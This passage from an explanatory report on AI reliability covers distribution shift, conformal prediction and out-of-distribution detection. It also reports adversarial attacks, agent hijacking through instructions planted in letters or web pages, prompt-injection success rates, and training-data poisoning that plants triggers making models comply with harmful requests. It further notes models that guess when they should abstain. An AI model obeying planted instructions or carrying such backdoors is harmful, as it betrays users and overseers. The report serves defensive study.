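|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | P(X) | P(Y ∣ X) | More patients are over 70, but the same signs still mean the same disease | More days reach 40°C, but such days bring the same demand as before |
| Label | P(Y) | P(X ∣ Y) | Flu becomes more common, with the same symptoms | Line faults become more common, with the same electrical signature |
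| Concept | P(Y ∣ X) | Often P(X) | A new drug suppresses fever, so a normal temperature no longer suggests that there is no infection | Households install solar panels, so a sunny day means less demand from the grid |

Real events often combine them. The COVID-19 pandemic brought hospitals different patients, a new disease and new treatments within a few months.

Label shift, such as a change in how common an illness is, can make a test's alarms much less trustworthy even if the test still distinguishes ill patients from healthy ones equally well. For example, a test might flag 90% of ill patients (its sensitivity) and clear 90% of healthy ones (its specificity). If 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, it flags 90 of them and 90 of the 900 healthy patients, so 50% of its alarms are right. If only 10 are ill, it flags 9 of them and 99 of the 990 healthy patients, so only about 8% of its alarms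 are right. A nurse who learned how far to trust the alarm at 10% prevalence would trust it too much at 1%.

A hospital that knows the new prevalence can correct for this. An alarm from this test multiplies the odds of illness by 0.9/0.1 = 9, so odds of 1 to 9 become even, and odds of 1 to 99 become 1 to 11. Concept shift is harder to correct because the old answers are no longer right, so the hospital has to collect new ones.

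### Conformal prediction step by step

Conformal prediction turns a model's single answer into a set of answers that contains the true one at a chosen rate. Coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the true answer. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains how to apply the method to any trained model. For example, if a model gives each of ten possible diagnoses a probability, a hospital could use those probabilities to produce a list for each patient that aims to include the true diagnosis for 90% of patients.

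1. The hospital takes 99 patients whose diagnoses it knows and whom the model did not meet in training. These are the calibration cases.
2. It gives each patient a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the true diagnosis. A high score means that the model was badly wrong.
3. It sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as its threshold. With n cases and a tolerated error rate α, the rule is to take score number (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, which here is 100 × 0.9 = 90.
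4. For a new patient, it lists every diagnosis that would score no more than the threshold. If the threshold is 0.85, that means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15.

The promise is that

P(the list contains the true diagnosis) ≥ 1 − α.

The 90% guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 99 old patients and the new one is equally likely. The new patient's score then has the same chance of taking any rank from 1 to 100. The list contains the true diagnosis whenever that rank is 90 or lower, so the chance that it contains the true diagnosis is at least 90%.

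This argument holds even if the model is poor. A model that assigned probabilities at random would still achieve 90% coverage, but its lists would contain about nine of the ten diagnoses. For a forecast of electricity demand, the score can be the size of the error. If the 90th smallest error is 400 megawatts, the company reports its forecast plus or minus 400 megawatts.

The 90% coverage is an average over possible sets of calibration patients, but a hospital has only one set. With 99 patients, its true coverage could easily be between 84% and 95%. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend using about 1,000 patients, which usually brings coverage to between 88% and 92%.

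It is also an average over patients. If the lists are right for 95% of patients in a group that makes up four fifths of the total, and for 70% of the rest, overall coverage is

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%.

The hospital has kept its promise, even though patients in the smaller group are six times as likely to get a wrong list. If the hospital knows which group each patient belongs to and has enough cases from each group, it can calibrate each one separately. But Angelopoulos and Bates note that promising 90% for every possible kind of patient is impossible in general.

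### Reweighting when the shift is known

Exchangeability fails as soon as new patients differ systematically from the calibration patients. If the hospital knows how they differ, it may be able to repair the promise. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) gives each calibration case the weight

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

and uses the weights when it picks the threshold. Suppose 20% of 1,000 calibration patients were over 70, but 60% of the patients at a second hospital are. Each older patient then counts as 0.6/0.2 = 3 patients and each younger one as 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, which gives the calibration set the second hospital's age mix.

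Reweighting makes the data less informative. These 1,000 patients now carry about as much information as 500 equally weighted ones, by a common formula that divides the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) derives how much coverage then varies from one calibration set to another. It varies most when the most heavily weighted cases also have the highest scores, which is quite likely here if older patients are harder to diagnose.

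The method works only if P(Y ∣ X) has stayed the same, so it can't correct for concept shift. *KMM-CP* (2026) adds that the guarantee is exact only when the weights are known, and that new inputs must fall where the calibration set has data. Estimating how much more common a particular chest X-ray has become is harder than counting patients over 70. If the calibration set included no children, no weight will make the lists valid for them. Similar reweighting works for label shift, with weights based on how common each diagnosis has become.

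### Bounds that loosen with the size of the shift

A weaker promise survives even if nobody knows what kind of shift has occurred. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any event. If a tenth of enemy vehicles get a new camouflage pattern and nothing else changes, the distance is at most 0.1. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves that a shift of size ρ costs at most ρ in coverage:

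coverage ≥ 1 − α − ρ.

With a 90% coverage target, a shift of 0.05 still leaves at least 85%, which may be tolerable. With a 99.9% target, the same shift guarantees only 94.9%, so the error rate could rise from 0.1% to 5.1%, or 51 times the promised rate. The guarantees that matter most for safety, those with very low error rates, are therefore the easiest to break. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) likewise points out that an additive loss is serious when the tolerated error is very small.

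Using the bound also requires knowing ρ. Measuring ρ generally takes correctly labelled cases from the new conditions, and anyone with enough of those could simply recalibrate. The bound is most useful when ρ has an obvious upper limit, for example because only 5% of a company's customers have moved to a new tariff.

After a large shift in the data, the bound on conformal prediction's coverage guarantees almost nothing. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined prediction tasks across the COVID-19 shift. In the tasks where coverage failed catastrophically, the gap between the old and new score distributions was between 0.68 and 0.96, where 1 means no overlap. Even with a gap of 0.68, the bound could guarantee at most 22% coverage for a 90% target.

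Barber and colleagues reduce the loss of coverage by giving recent data more weight. Suppose observations are independent and each counts 1% less than the one after it. If conditions drift by at most ε per step, coverage falls by at most 200ε, so a drift of 0.0001 per step lowers it by at most two percentage points. After a sudden change, coverage falls by at most 0.99ᵏ, where k is the number of observations since the change. That limit is 37 points after 100 observations and 5 points after 300. Collecting 300 observations takes about six days at one every half hour, but about ten months at one a day.

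The researchers tested this on electricity records from 1996 to 1999, predicting the power flow between the Australian states of New South Wales and Victoria from prices and demand in each. With a target of 90%, ordinary conformal prediction covered 85.2%, so it missed about one and a half times as often as it should have. The shortfall came mainly during a long stretch in the middle of the period, when the flows were noisier. Weighting recent data more heavily raised coverage to 89.0%. When the forecasting model was also weighted this way, coverage was 89.3% and the intervals were narrower than those from the ordinary method. When the researchers shuffled the observations, the ordinary method covered 89.9%, which confirms that change over time had caused the problem.

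Barber and colleagues also describe an approach from Gibbs and Candès, who in 2021 proposed adjusting the intervals continually according to recent coverage, widening them when too many outcomes fall outside. This suits grids, where the true demand is known within the hour, better than clinics, where a diagnosis may take weeks. But the method guarantees coverage only on average over the long run. A forecaster could miss every hour of a three-day storm and make up for it over a calm month, so the guarantee would be of little help to the control room during the storm.

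### Training for the worst plausible shift

The methods so far leave the model alone and adjust how people use its output. Distributionally robust training changes the model. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the data available. The robust version chooses the model whose loss is lowest under the worst distribution within a distance r of those data:

minimise over models the maximum, over all P within r of the data, of the average loss under P.

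Suppose one sepsis model is wrong for 4% of surgical patients and 20% of other patients, while a second is wrong for 8% of both. In training, 10% of patients were non-surgical, so the first model's average error was 5.6% and ordinary training would select it. If the non-surgical share might rise to 50%, the first model's error could reach 12% and robust training would select the second. If the share could rise only to 20%, the first would still be better, with an error of 7.2%. As long as the shift doesn't happen, the second model's error is 2.4 percentage points higher than the first's.

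Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) quantify this trade-off in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*. With ordinary training, the limit on the extra loss in new conditions grows in proportion to the full size of the shift. With robust training, the limit depends only on the part of the shift beyond r, the size of shift prepared for, plus a penalty that grows with r. If demand moves by 300 megawatts and a company has prepared for 200, the limit depends on the remaining 100 plus the penalty for preparing for 200.

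Choosing r takes knowledge that the training data don't contain. According to the paper, reliable learning under arbitrary shifts is generally impossible without any information about the shift. If people know how large the shift will be but not its direction, the paper's analysis favours the method above. If they know the direction but may badly underestimate the size, a related method, robust satisficing, can do better. It sets an acceptable average loss and limits how fast the loss can grow as conditions move away from the training data. The researchers tested both methods on an inventory problem with rising demand, where the robust plans involved buying more stock in advance and relying less on emergency orders. A grid operator who expects electric cars to increase demand, but doesn't know by how much, faces a similar choice about reserve power.

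### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A model that can't be accurate on inputs unlike its training data may still be able to detect them, abstain and leave them to a person. Suppose a model makes 80 errors in 1,000 cases, and it abstains on the 100 where its confidence score is lowest. If those include 50 of the errors, 30 errors remain in the 900 cases it decides, and its error rate falls from 8% to 3.3%.

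A classifier's low confidence is an unreliable sign that an input is unfamiliar. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that a classifier's uncertainty is about which of its known classes an input belongs to. A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs may be unsure about a blurred picture of a cat, although cats are familiar, and may confidently label an aeroplane "dog" if the image has the features that separate dogs from cats.

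Other detectors flag unfamiliar inputs by measuring how far they lie from the training data in the model's internal representation. Researchers trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training had never required it to tell dogs from cats, so it represented them in much the same way. A standard distance detector scored 0.537 on AUROC, compared with 0.5 for guessing. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random unfamiliar input as stranger than a random familiar one. Larger models and more data did not remove the underlying problem. Keeping only the most useful features improved detectors by more than 10 percentage points on average, but which features were useful depended on the unfamiliar images.

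Theory explains why no detector works for everything. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that detection can't be learned in general when familiar and unfamiliar inputs may overlap. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that it can be impossible even if they never overlap. A finite sample does not show what lies between its points. A detector trained only on heart rates of 70 and 72 can't determine whether 71 is normal, and has to treat it as normal by assumption.

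Detecting unfamiliar inputs becomes possible under suitable assumptions. If every unfamiliar input lies at least a known distance from all familiar ones, a detector can accept whatever lies within that distance of a training example and reject everything else. It may need a great many examples, since even ten vital signs, each divided into ten levels, have ten billion combinations. Fang and colleagues also find that detection is learnable for images that clearly differ from the familiar ones in content and style. An X-ray model can therefore learn to reject a holiday photograph, but the more important task of rejecting an X-ray that shows a new lung disease is much harder.

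A detector that reduces each input to a single score can also miss unfamiliar inputs. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) extends a 2021 result that, for almost any such score, some different distribution of inputs produces exactly the same scores. For example, a detector based on an image's average brightness would accept any image with the usual brightness.

Detectors that adjust themselves to new data have another difficulty. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) states it as a theorem about two situations that the data cannot distinguish. Suppose a hospital sets its detector to flag the highest 5% of readings, and a year later 14.5% exceed the threshold. Its patients may be sicker, or a faulty machine may be producing 10% of the readings, all of them high, while the other 90% follow the same pattern as before. Both explanations can give the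 same readings. If the hospital raises the threshold until it flags 5% again and the machine is at fault, it will catch only about a third of the false readings. If it leaves the threshold alone and the patients really are sicker, its false alarms will nearly triple. The readings alone cannot show which explanation is right, but examining a few dozen of the flagged patients probably would.

Tests before deployment can also miss a weakness. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, construct two models that differ only in how they use an input that is always zero during testing, such as a sensor that responds only in extreme conditions. The models give identical answers in every test, so they have the same accuracy and coverage, but one fails when the sensor becomes active. The researchers conclude that testers also need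 evidence about how a model reaches its answers, although explanations can become unreliable under shift too. Their theorem covers only evidence gathered before the shift, so software that monitors incoming data could still detect the sensor's activity. In their experiments, a monitor that worked without access to the correct answers cut errors by 28% when used to decide whether a model should abstain.

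Abstention also sends people the most work when they are busiest. A model that normally refers 10% of cases to doctors might refer 40% in a pandemic, and a power grid model might similarly refer more decisions to operators in an exceptionally severe storm.

### Sepsis alerts in American hospitals

Epic Systems' sepsis model is a well-documented example of a narrow model with disappointing results in use. Epic, which supplies electronic health records, released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals used it to predict which patients would develop sepsis. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published an outside test. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports that, at standard alert thresholds, the model caught 33% of cases and 12% of its alerts were right.

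Distribution shift did not cause all of the gap between Epic's figures and these. One of the Michigan researchers says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise. The two sides were therefore using different definitions of sepsis. The model also took antibiotics as an input, and doctors often prescribe these because they already suspect an infection. Later tests elsewhere gave very uneven results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports outside AUROC estimates ranging from 0.47 to 0.83, where AUROC is the chance that a patient with sepsis scores higher than one without.

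Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can fine-tune on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it. It performed better than the first version at every site.

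| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The same score means different things in different places. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases. Differences in sepsis prevalence can't fully explain the table, because AUROC does not depend on prevalence. The researchers suspect that sepsis is harder to predict when it begins in hospital, in patients with complicated illnesses, than when patients arrive with it.

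The 60% figure also overstates the share of sepsis cases the model could catch. The model gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the study left out patients who developed sepsis before then. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of cases, so the model could have caught only about 42% of all cases there. Staff would also have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis in the following 12 hours.

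A model can even shift its own data, because an alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which form part of the study's definition of sepsis. The alert can therefore make a patient more likely to meet that definition. Wong and colleagues found no change in the rate of sepsis after the new model came into use, which suggests the effect was small. They recommend that every hospital test the model on its own patients. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 health organisations still used the first. Automated checks like those planned in PRECISE-AI could make local testing routine. ARPA-H's *PRECISE-AI Frequently Asked Questions* includes a measure of the delay between a harmful shift and its detection.

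### Language models outside their calibration data

A hospital can calibrate a sepsis model on last year's patients, but a general-purpose model has no equivalent set of cases because it has no single task. Conformal prediction still works if someone collects questions from one real use and calibrates on those, although the guarantee then covers only that use and that version of the model.

In *C-GRPO* (2026), researchers calibrated a small language model on school mathematics problems, with a coverage target of 88%, and then tested it on other subjects. Coverage stayed above the theoretical minimum even on very difficult science questions. This is mildly encouraging, but the minimum falls the further the test subject is from mathematics, so staying above it may not mean much.

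Small changes to a medical question can affect a model's accuracy more than a change of subject. In 2025 Bedi and colleagues replaced the correct option in multiple-choice medical questions with "none of the other answers". The questions still needed much the same reasoning, but accuracy fell by roughly 9 to 38 percentage points across the six language models they tested. These models are now old, and the two trained to reason at length lost the least. Still, the result is another reason not to rely on exam scores alone.

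Newer models know far more, but many still answer when they should abstain. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, looks at the factual questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), the firm reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), it reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

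Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. The first guesses wrong on 59% of the other 400 and declines the rest, so 236 of its 836 answers, about 28%, are wrong. The second guesses wrong on only 4%, so 16 of its 616 answers, under 3%, are wrong. For a doctor who can't check every answer, that difference could matter more than a few points of accuracy. The wrong-guess rate needs to be read alongside accuracy, because a model that declined every question would score 0%, the best possible rate.

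## What defences withstand when an attacker adapts

An attacker looks for a model's weaknesses, picks the input change that does the most damage, and can pick another once the defender responds. A new scanner or a hot summer also changes the model's inputs, but the change isn't aimed at those weaknesses. The bounds for distribution shift offer little protection against an attacker because they assume the shift is small or of a known kind.

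### Threat models

A threat model describes an attacker's goal, knowledge and access. For example, an intruder might want a power company's demand forecast to come out too low one winter evening. The company has to decide whether to assume he has a copy of the forecasting model, and how many meters to assume he can alter. A model that copes with false readings from 5 of its 1,000 meters may fail when 200 are false, so a buyer can't use the claim "robust to tampering" without these details.

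The same model can look secure or insecure depending on the environment it works in. In February 2026 Anthropic published a system card (a developer's report on its tests of a model) for Claude Opus 4.6. According to VentureBeat, attackers who tried to hijack the model in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. When the model worked through a graphical interface, 57.1% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt, even with added safeguards.

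Attackers can reach a model in three main ways.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Altered input | The data that a model classifies or forecasts from | Paint that makes a tank look like a lorry to a camera |
| Hostile instructions | Text that a language model reads while doing a task | A line in a referral letter that directs an assistant to send a patient's file elsewhere |
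| Poisoned training data | The examples that a model learns from | Web pages that teach a model to misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears |

A mammogram classifier can't follow written instructions, so its developer mainly has to worry about altered images and poisoned data. A general-purpose model is vulnerable to both of those attacks, to malicious written instructions, and to users who ask it for help with something harmful.

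### Training against the worst change

Tiny changes to an image can defeat a model because their effects add up. Suppose a very simple model multiplies each of the 150,528 values in a colour image by 0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results. An attacker who shifts every value by 4/255, always in the damaging direction, moves the total by 150,528 × 0.01 × 4/255, or about 23.6. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about 0.06. The attacker's shifts have about 388 times the effect (the square root of 150,528), although a person would barely notice either change. Real networks are more complicated but have much the same weakness, so a model that copes well with scanner noise may still be easy to attack.

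Adversarial training tries to remove this weakness by training a network on the worst changes instead of the original images. If θ stands for the network's weights, L for the loss and ε for the largest change allowed, the developer wants to solve

min over θ of the average, over training examples (x, y), of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

The attacker solves the maximum inside the brackets by finding the change δ that makes the network most wrong about x, and the developer solves the minimum outside by finding weights that do well despite that change. In practice, the training software takes a batch of images, searches for a damaging change to each, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed images. It then searches again, because the old changes no longer do as much damage. If each search takes ten steps, training takes roughly ten times as much computation.

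Adversarial training has the same min-max form as robust training for distribution shift, but it searches for the worst change to each image rather than a single worst distribution of cases. For a large network, this search is approximate and may miss the most damaging change, so adversarial training does not guarantee robustness.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The table gives the most robust model on each of three sets of photographs. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small pictures in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger ones in 1,000 classes. The figures for performance under attack come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that runs the same four attacks on every model.

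| Photographs | Largest change to any value | Most robust model, no attack | Same model, under attack | Best ordinary model, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

An ordinary network usually scores close to zero under such attacks, so the benefit is large. However, robust models are much less accurate when there is no attack, and Bunzel complains that papers on them rarely report what an ordinary model would have scored. Some of the gap in the table arises because the best ordinary models have different designs. The 30 robust ImageNet models are on average 17.9 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary model, but 8.5 points less accurate than an ordinary model of the same or a similar design. The loss of accuracy has also been shrinking. New robust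 ImageNet models averaged 62.6% without an attack in 2019 and 77.4% in 2024, the year of the leaderboard's latest entries.

Robustness figures measured under attack are upper limits, since a fifth attack might work where four have failed. A certificate gives a lower limit. For CIFAR-10 and the same size of change, one of the networks described in the 2026 verification contest was provably robust on 35% of photographs, compared with the 75.3% measured under attack here. Differences between the two networks explain part of the gap. Undiscovered attacks or robustness that nobody can yet prove may explain the rest.

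### From pixels to painted vehicles

An attacker who wants to fool a camera usually can't edit its images. A painted pattern has to work from many distances and angles and in different light, and brightness changes of 4/255 would disappear in the camera's own noise. But the attacker can change part of the scene as much as they like. In 2018 Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and a classifier identified it as a different sign in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car.

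A robust accuracy of 62% on ImageNet therefore cannot be used to estimate how well a targeting aid would perform against painted vehicles. The aid's accuracy could be higher, because physical attacks are harder to carry out, or lower, because the model was not trained on changes such as stickers and paint. *Auto-ART* (2026) gives a reason for pessimism. It tested ten models from the CIFAR-10 leaderboard against several kinds of change, including large changes to a few values, and found worst-case failures that the usual single figure does not show.

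The min-max method carries over if the developer lets the inner search make the changes a real attacker could make. For a camera, those would be patches and paint at various angles. An intruder on a power grid may control a few meters completely and the rest not at all, so a forecasting model's training should include arbitrary values from a few meters. Someone still has to guess how many meters an intruder could control.

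### Adaptive evaluation

A fixed test measures whether a defence stops existing attacks. In an adaptive evaluation, testers who know how the defence works design new attacks to get past it. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues found a way around each of 13 published defences for image models, even though the defences' developers had tried to test them adaptively. Some defences only make a damaging input harder to find with the usual search method, so a tester who searches differently can still find it.

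*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) notes that defences for language models have followed the same pattern, performing strongly on fixed benchmarks but failing once attackers could adapt.

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* shows how much more often attacks can succeed when the attacker adapts. Agent hijacking means placing malicious instructions in data that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page, so that the agent does something its user never asked for. CAISI tested an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024. The strongest known attack succeeded in 11% of cases. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks using some of the tasks in a simulated office, and tried them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded in 81% of cases.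 The new attacks also worked in simulated banking, travel and messaging, so an attacker may not need to know much about the particular system.

Reports should state the testers' skill, time and access along with the success rate, because the next attacker may have more skill or time than the testers had.

### What a hundred attempts do to a 99% defence

Most attackers can try more than once. If a defence stops each attempt with probability 0.99 and the attempts are independent, it stops all of n attempts with probability 0.99ⁿ. For 100 attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is

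1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.37 = 63%.

To keep the chance of at least one successful attack below 1% over 100 attempts, a defence would have to stop about 99.99% of them. Limiting the number of attempts can be easier than improving the defence that much. An intruder who can submit false meter readings every half hour gets 48 attempts a day, which gives him a 38% chance of getting at least one past a defence that stops 99% of them. If the energy company switches to manual forecasting after three rejected submissions, his chance falls to 3%. This works only if the company notices the rejected attempts and the intruder can't practise on his own copy of the model.

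Real attack attempts are not independent of one another. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports figures from Gray Swan, a security firm, for very strong prompt injection attacks.

| Attempts | Measured success against Claude Opus 4.5 | Success if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

Because situations differ, measured success rates probably rise more slowly than they would if attempts were independent. In some situations an early attempt succeeds, and in others all hundred fail. CAISI also found a slower rise with five malicious tasks, where 25 attempts raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate would have reached almost 100%. Adaptation can make the rate rise faster, because an attacker who learns from each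 failure may do better on the fiftieth attempt than on the first. A calculation that assumes independent attempts is therefore a useful warning but can't replace a measurement.

Averages over tasks can also mislead, because some tasks do more harm than others. CAISI's five tasks included sending a harmless email and running a malicious program that could give an attacker control of the user's computer. Running the program succeeded often. Copying and deleting the user's largest files succeeded less often, but a hospital would still care much more about that than about the email.

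### Measured progress since 2025

General-purpose models have become harder to hijack. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that, in Gray Swan's general test, the rate of successful attacks within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for its successor, Opus 5. When Opus 5 browsed the web with Anthropic's own software, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. This is impressive, given that OpenAI had said in December 2025 that the problem might never be fully solved. The scenarios aren't a random sample of future attacks, but even if they were, the true success rate could be as high as 2.3%, the 95% upper bound given by the rule of three.

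Progress continued in September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, calls it the company's most robust model to that date on an external test of hostile instructions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that it roughly matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every such test in the card. However, in tests without the safeguards that Anthropic adds in production, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests from users less often than any other model in the comparison. A hospital worried about hostile instructions in letters could therefore reasonably rank the two models differently from one worried about malicious requests from staff.

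Figures from different cards are hard to compare. According to VentureBeat, an automated attacker that adapts to the model succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts against Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, and in 2.09% with added safeguards. A few months earlier, Opus 4.6 had stopped every attempt in a coding environment. This doesn't show that the newer model was weaker unless the attackers were equally strong and the tasks equally hard.

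*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the government evaluators at CAISI, analyses a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 leading models. Every model was hijacked at least once. Some were hijacked far more often than others, and the more capable models were not always more secure. Attacks that worked on the more secure models tended to work on the less secure ones too, but not the other way round. A buyer can therefore reduce the risk considerably by choosing a more secure model, but none of the models in the contest would have eliminated it.

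Some of the progress may come from a form of adversarial training for language models. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained through self-play to attack other models, so that it can find and fix their weaknesses before release. OpenAI built it partly because its latest models had already saturated the usual robustness tests. As in the min-max problem, one side searches for the worst input while the other learns to withstand it. However, no ε limits the changes to a sentence, so the training covers only the kinds of attack GPT-Red finds, and a human attacker may think of others.

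### Two hundred and fifty poisoned documents

Language models learn from enormous amounts of text collected from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of this text, such as 0.1%, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text, which taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase without changing their other behaviour.

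The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If the attack had required 0.1% of that text, the attacker would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same average length.

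In other experiments, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data. The researchers made an existing model switch from English to German after a trigger. They also poisoned the later, smaller stage of training in which developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests, so that the model complied whenever the trigger appeared. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely reduced the attack's success. This matters to a hospital or defence ministry that adapts a bought model using examples from contractors.

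Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal such a trigger, because the poisoned models behaved normally without it.

Souly and colleagues acknowledge important limits to the result. Gibberish and a change of language are simple behaviours, and a trigger that makes an agent carry out a complicated plan might need many more examples. The researchers didn't test whether triggers planted in the first stage of training survive the safety training that follows. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching trigger. The largest model they tested had 13 billion parameters, so the claim that the number of examples stays constant is an extrapolation for larger models. The figure of 250 also doesn't transfer to a mammogram classifier, whose developer can often trace every training image to a hospital.

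### Limits that hold when the model is fooled

CAISI explains that hostile instructions are hard to stop because an agent usually receives its developer's instructions and outside data as one input. Older software had a similar flaw that let text typed into a web form act as a database command. Programmers largely fixed it by sending commands and data separately. A language model can't separate the two as firmly, so designers put a boundary around the model instead.

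*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) compared nine defences against an automated attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds. The attacker tried to make a model reveal secrets contained in its instructions. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only a check in ordinary code held. It examined each answer before the user received it and let no secret through in 15,000 attacks. The task favoured this defence because a programmer can give the code the exact secrets to look for, whereas no comparable code can recognise every piece of bad medical advice.

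Limiting an agent's permissions is more widely useful, because the limits work the same way against attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Qi and colleagues recommend giving an agent only the tools and passwords that a task needs, running it in a sandbox (a closed environment that limits what it can access) and checking permission before each action. DARPA wants sandboxes whose designers assume that the agent inside can't be trusted. These measures restrict what a fooled model can do, but they can't make its answers correct.

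Suppose an analyst uses a targeting aid, a narrow model that marks possible tanks in drone video. The enemy can't reach the software but controls how its own vehicles look. If it captures a drone, it can practise on the model as often as it likes before its first real attempt. Ordinary software can reject any target outside an agreed area or on a list of protected sites, and the aid needs no connection to the weapon. These measures can prevent wrongful strikes, but they don't help find a tank hidden by paint. A radar that works independently of the camera forces the enemy to fool both. If analysts also use a general-purpose model to summarise captured documents, the enemy can plant instructions in them, so that model should not have permission to edit the target list.

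An intruder in a power company's network could alter the readings that a grid-control model uses to decide which lines to switch. The company can use the Department of Energy's Mjölnir platform to measure how known attacks affect the model. Software that checks each proposal against the power-flow equations relies on the same readings. An intruder who controls enough meters can keep the false readings consistent with one another, so that a dangerous proposal passes the check. The company can make this harder by putting some sensors on a separate network. Protective relays disconnect an overloaded line using their own local measurements, so they work even if both the model and the checking software are using false readings. The intruder might still cause a local power cut by making the relays trip.

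A clinical assistant built on a general-purpose model that reads referral letters, emails and uploaded files can be attacked by anyone who can send the hospital a document. To steal records through it, an attacker needs the assistant to read their text, have access to private data and be able to send data out. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta", and removing any one part prevents the theft. An assistant that summarises letters has to read outside text, but it doesn't need to send email. The hospital can also limit the assistant's password to the current patient's record, so that a successful attack would expose at most one record instead of, say, all 500,000.

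The hospital can separate the data further by using two models. One reads the letter and can only fill in a form with fixed fields, such as a date, a drug from an approved list and a dose. The other has access to the hospital's tools but receives only the completed form, so no sentence from the letter reaches it. This makes the assistant less flexible, and a hostile letter can still get a wrong dose into the form. Pharmacy software that enforces a maximum dose would not catch an ordinary dose of penicillin for a patient who is allergic to it, unless the software takes the allergy list from the hospital's record instead of from the model's summary.

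## Whether explanations of single decisions make AI safe to use

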